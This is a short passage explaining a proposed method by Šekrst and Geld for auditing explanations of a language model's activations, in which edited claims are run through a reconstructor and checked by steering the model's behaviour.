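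Šekrst and Geld propose testing important claims one at a time, using the method from the rhyming experiment. An auditor would edit the part of an explanation that describes what the model is doing and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. If it does, that would be good evidence that the activation matters to the behaviour, although several descriptions might predict the same change. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because steering worked only about half the time even for the rabbit rhyme.
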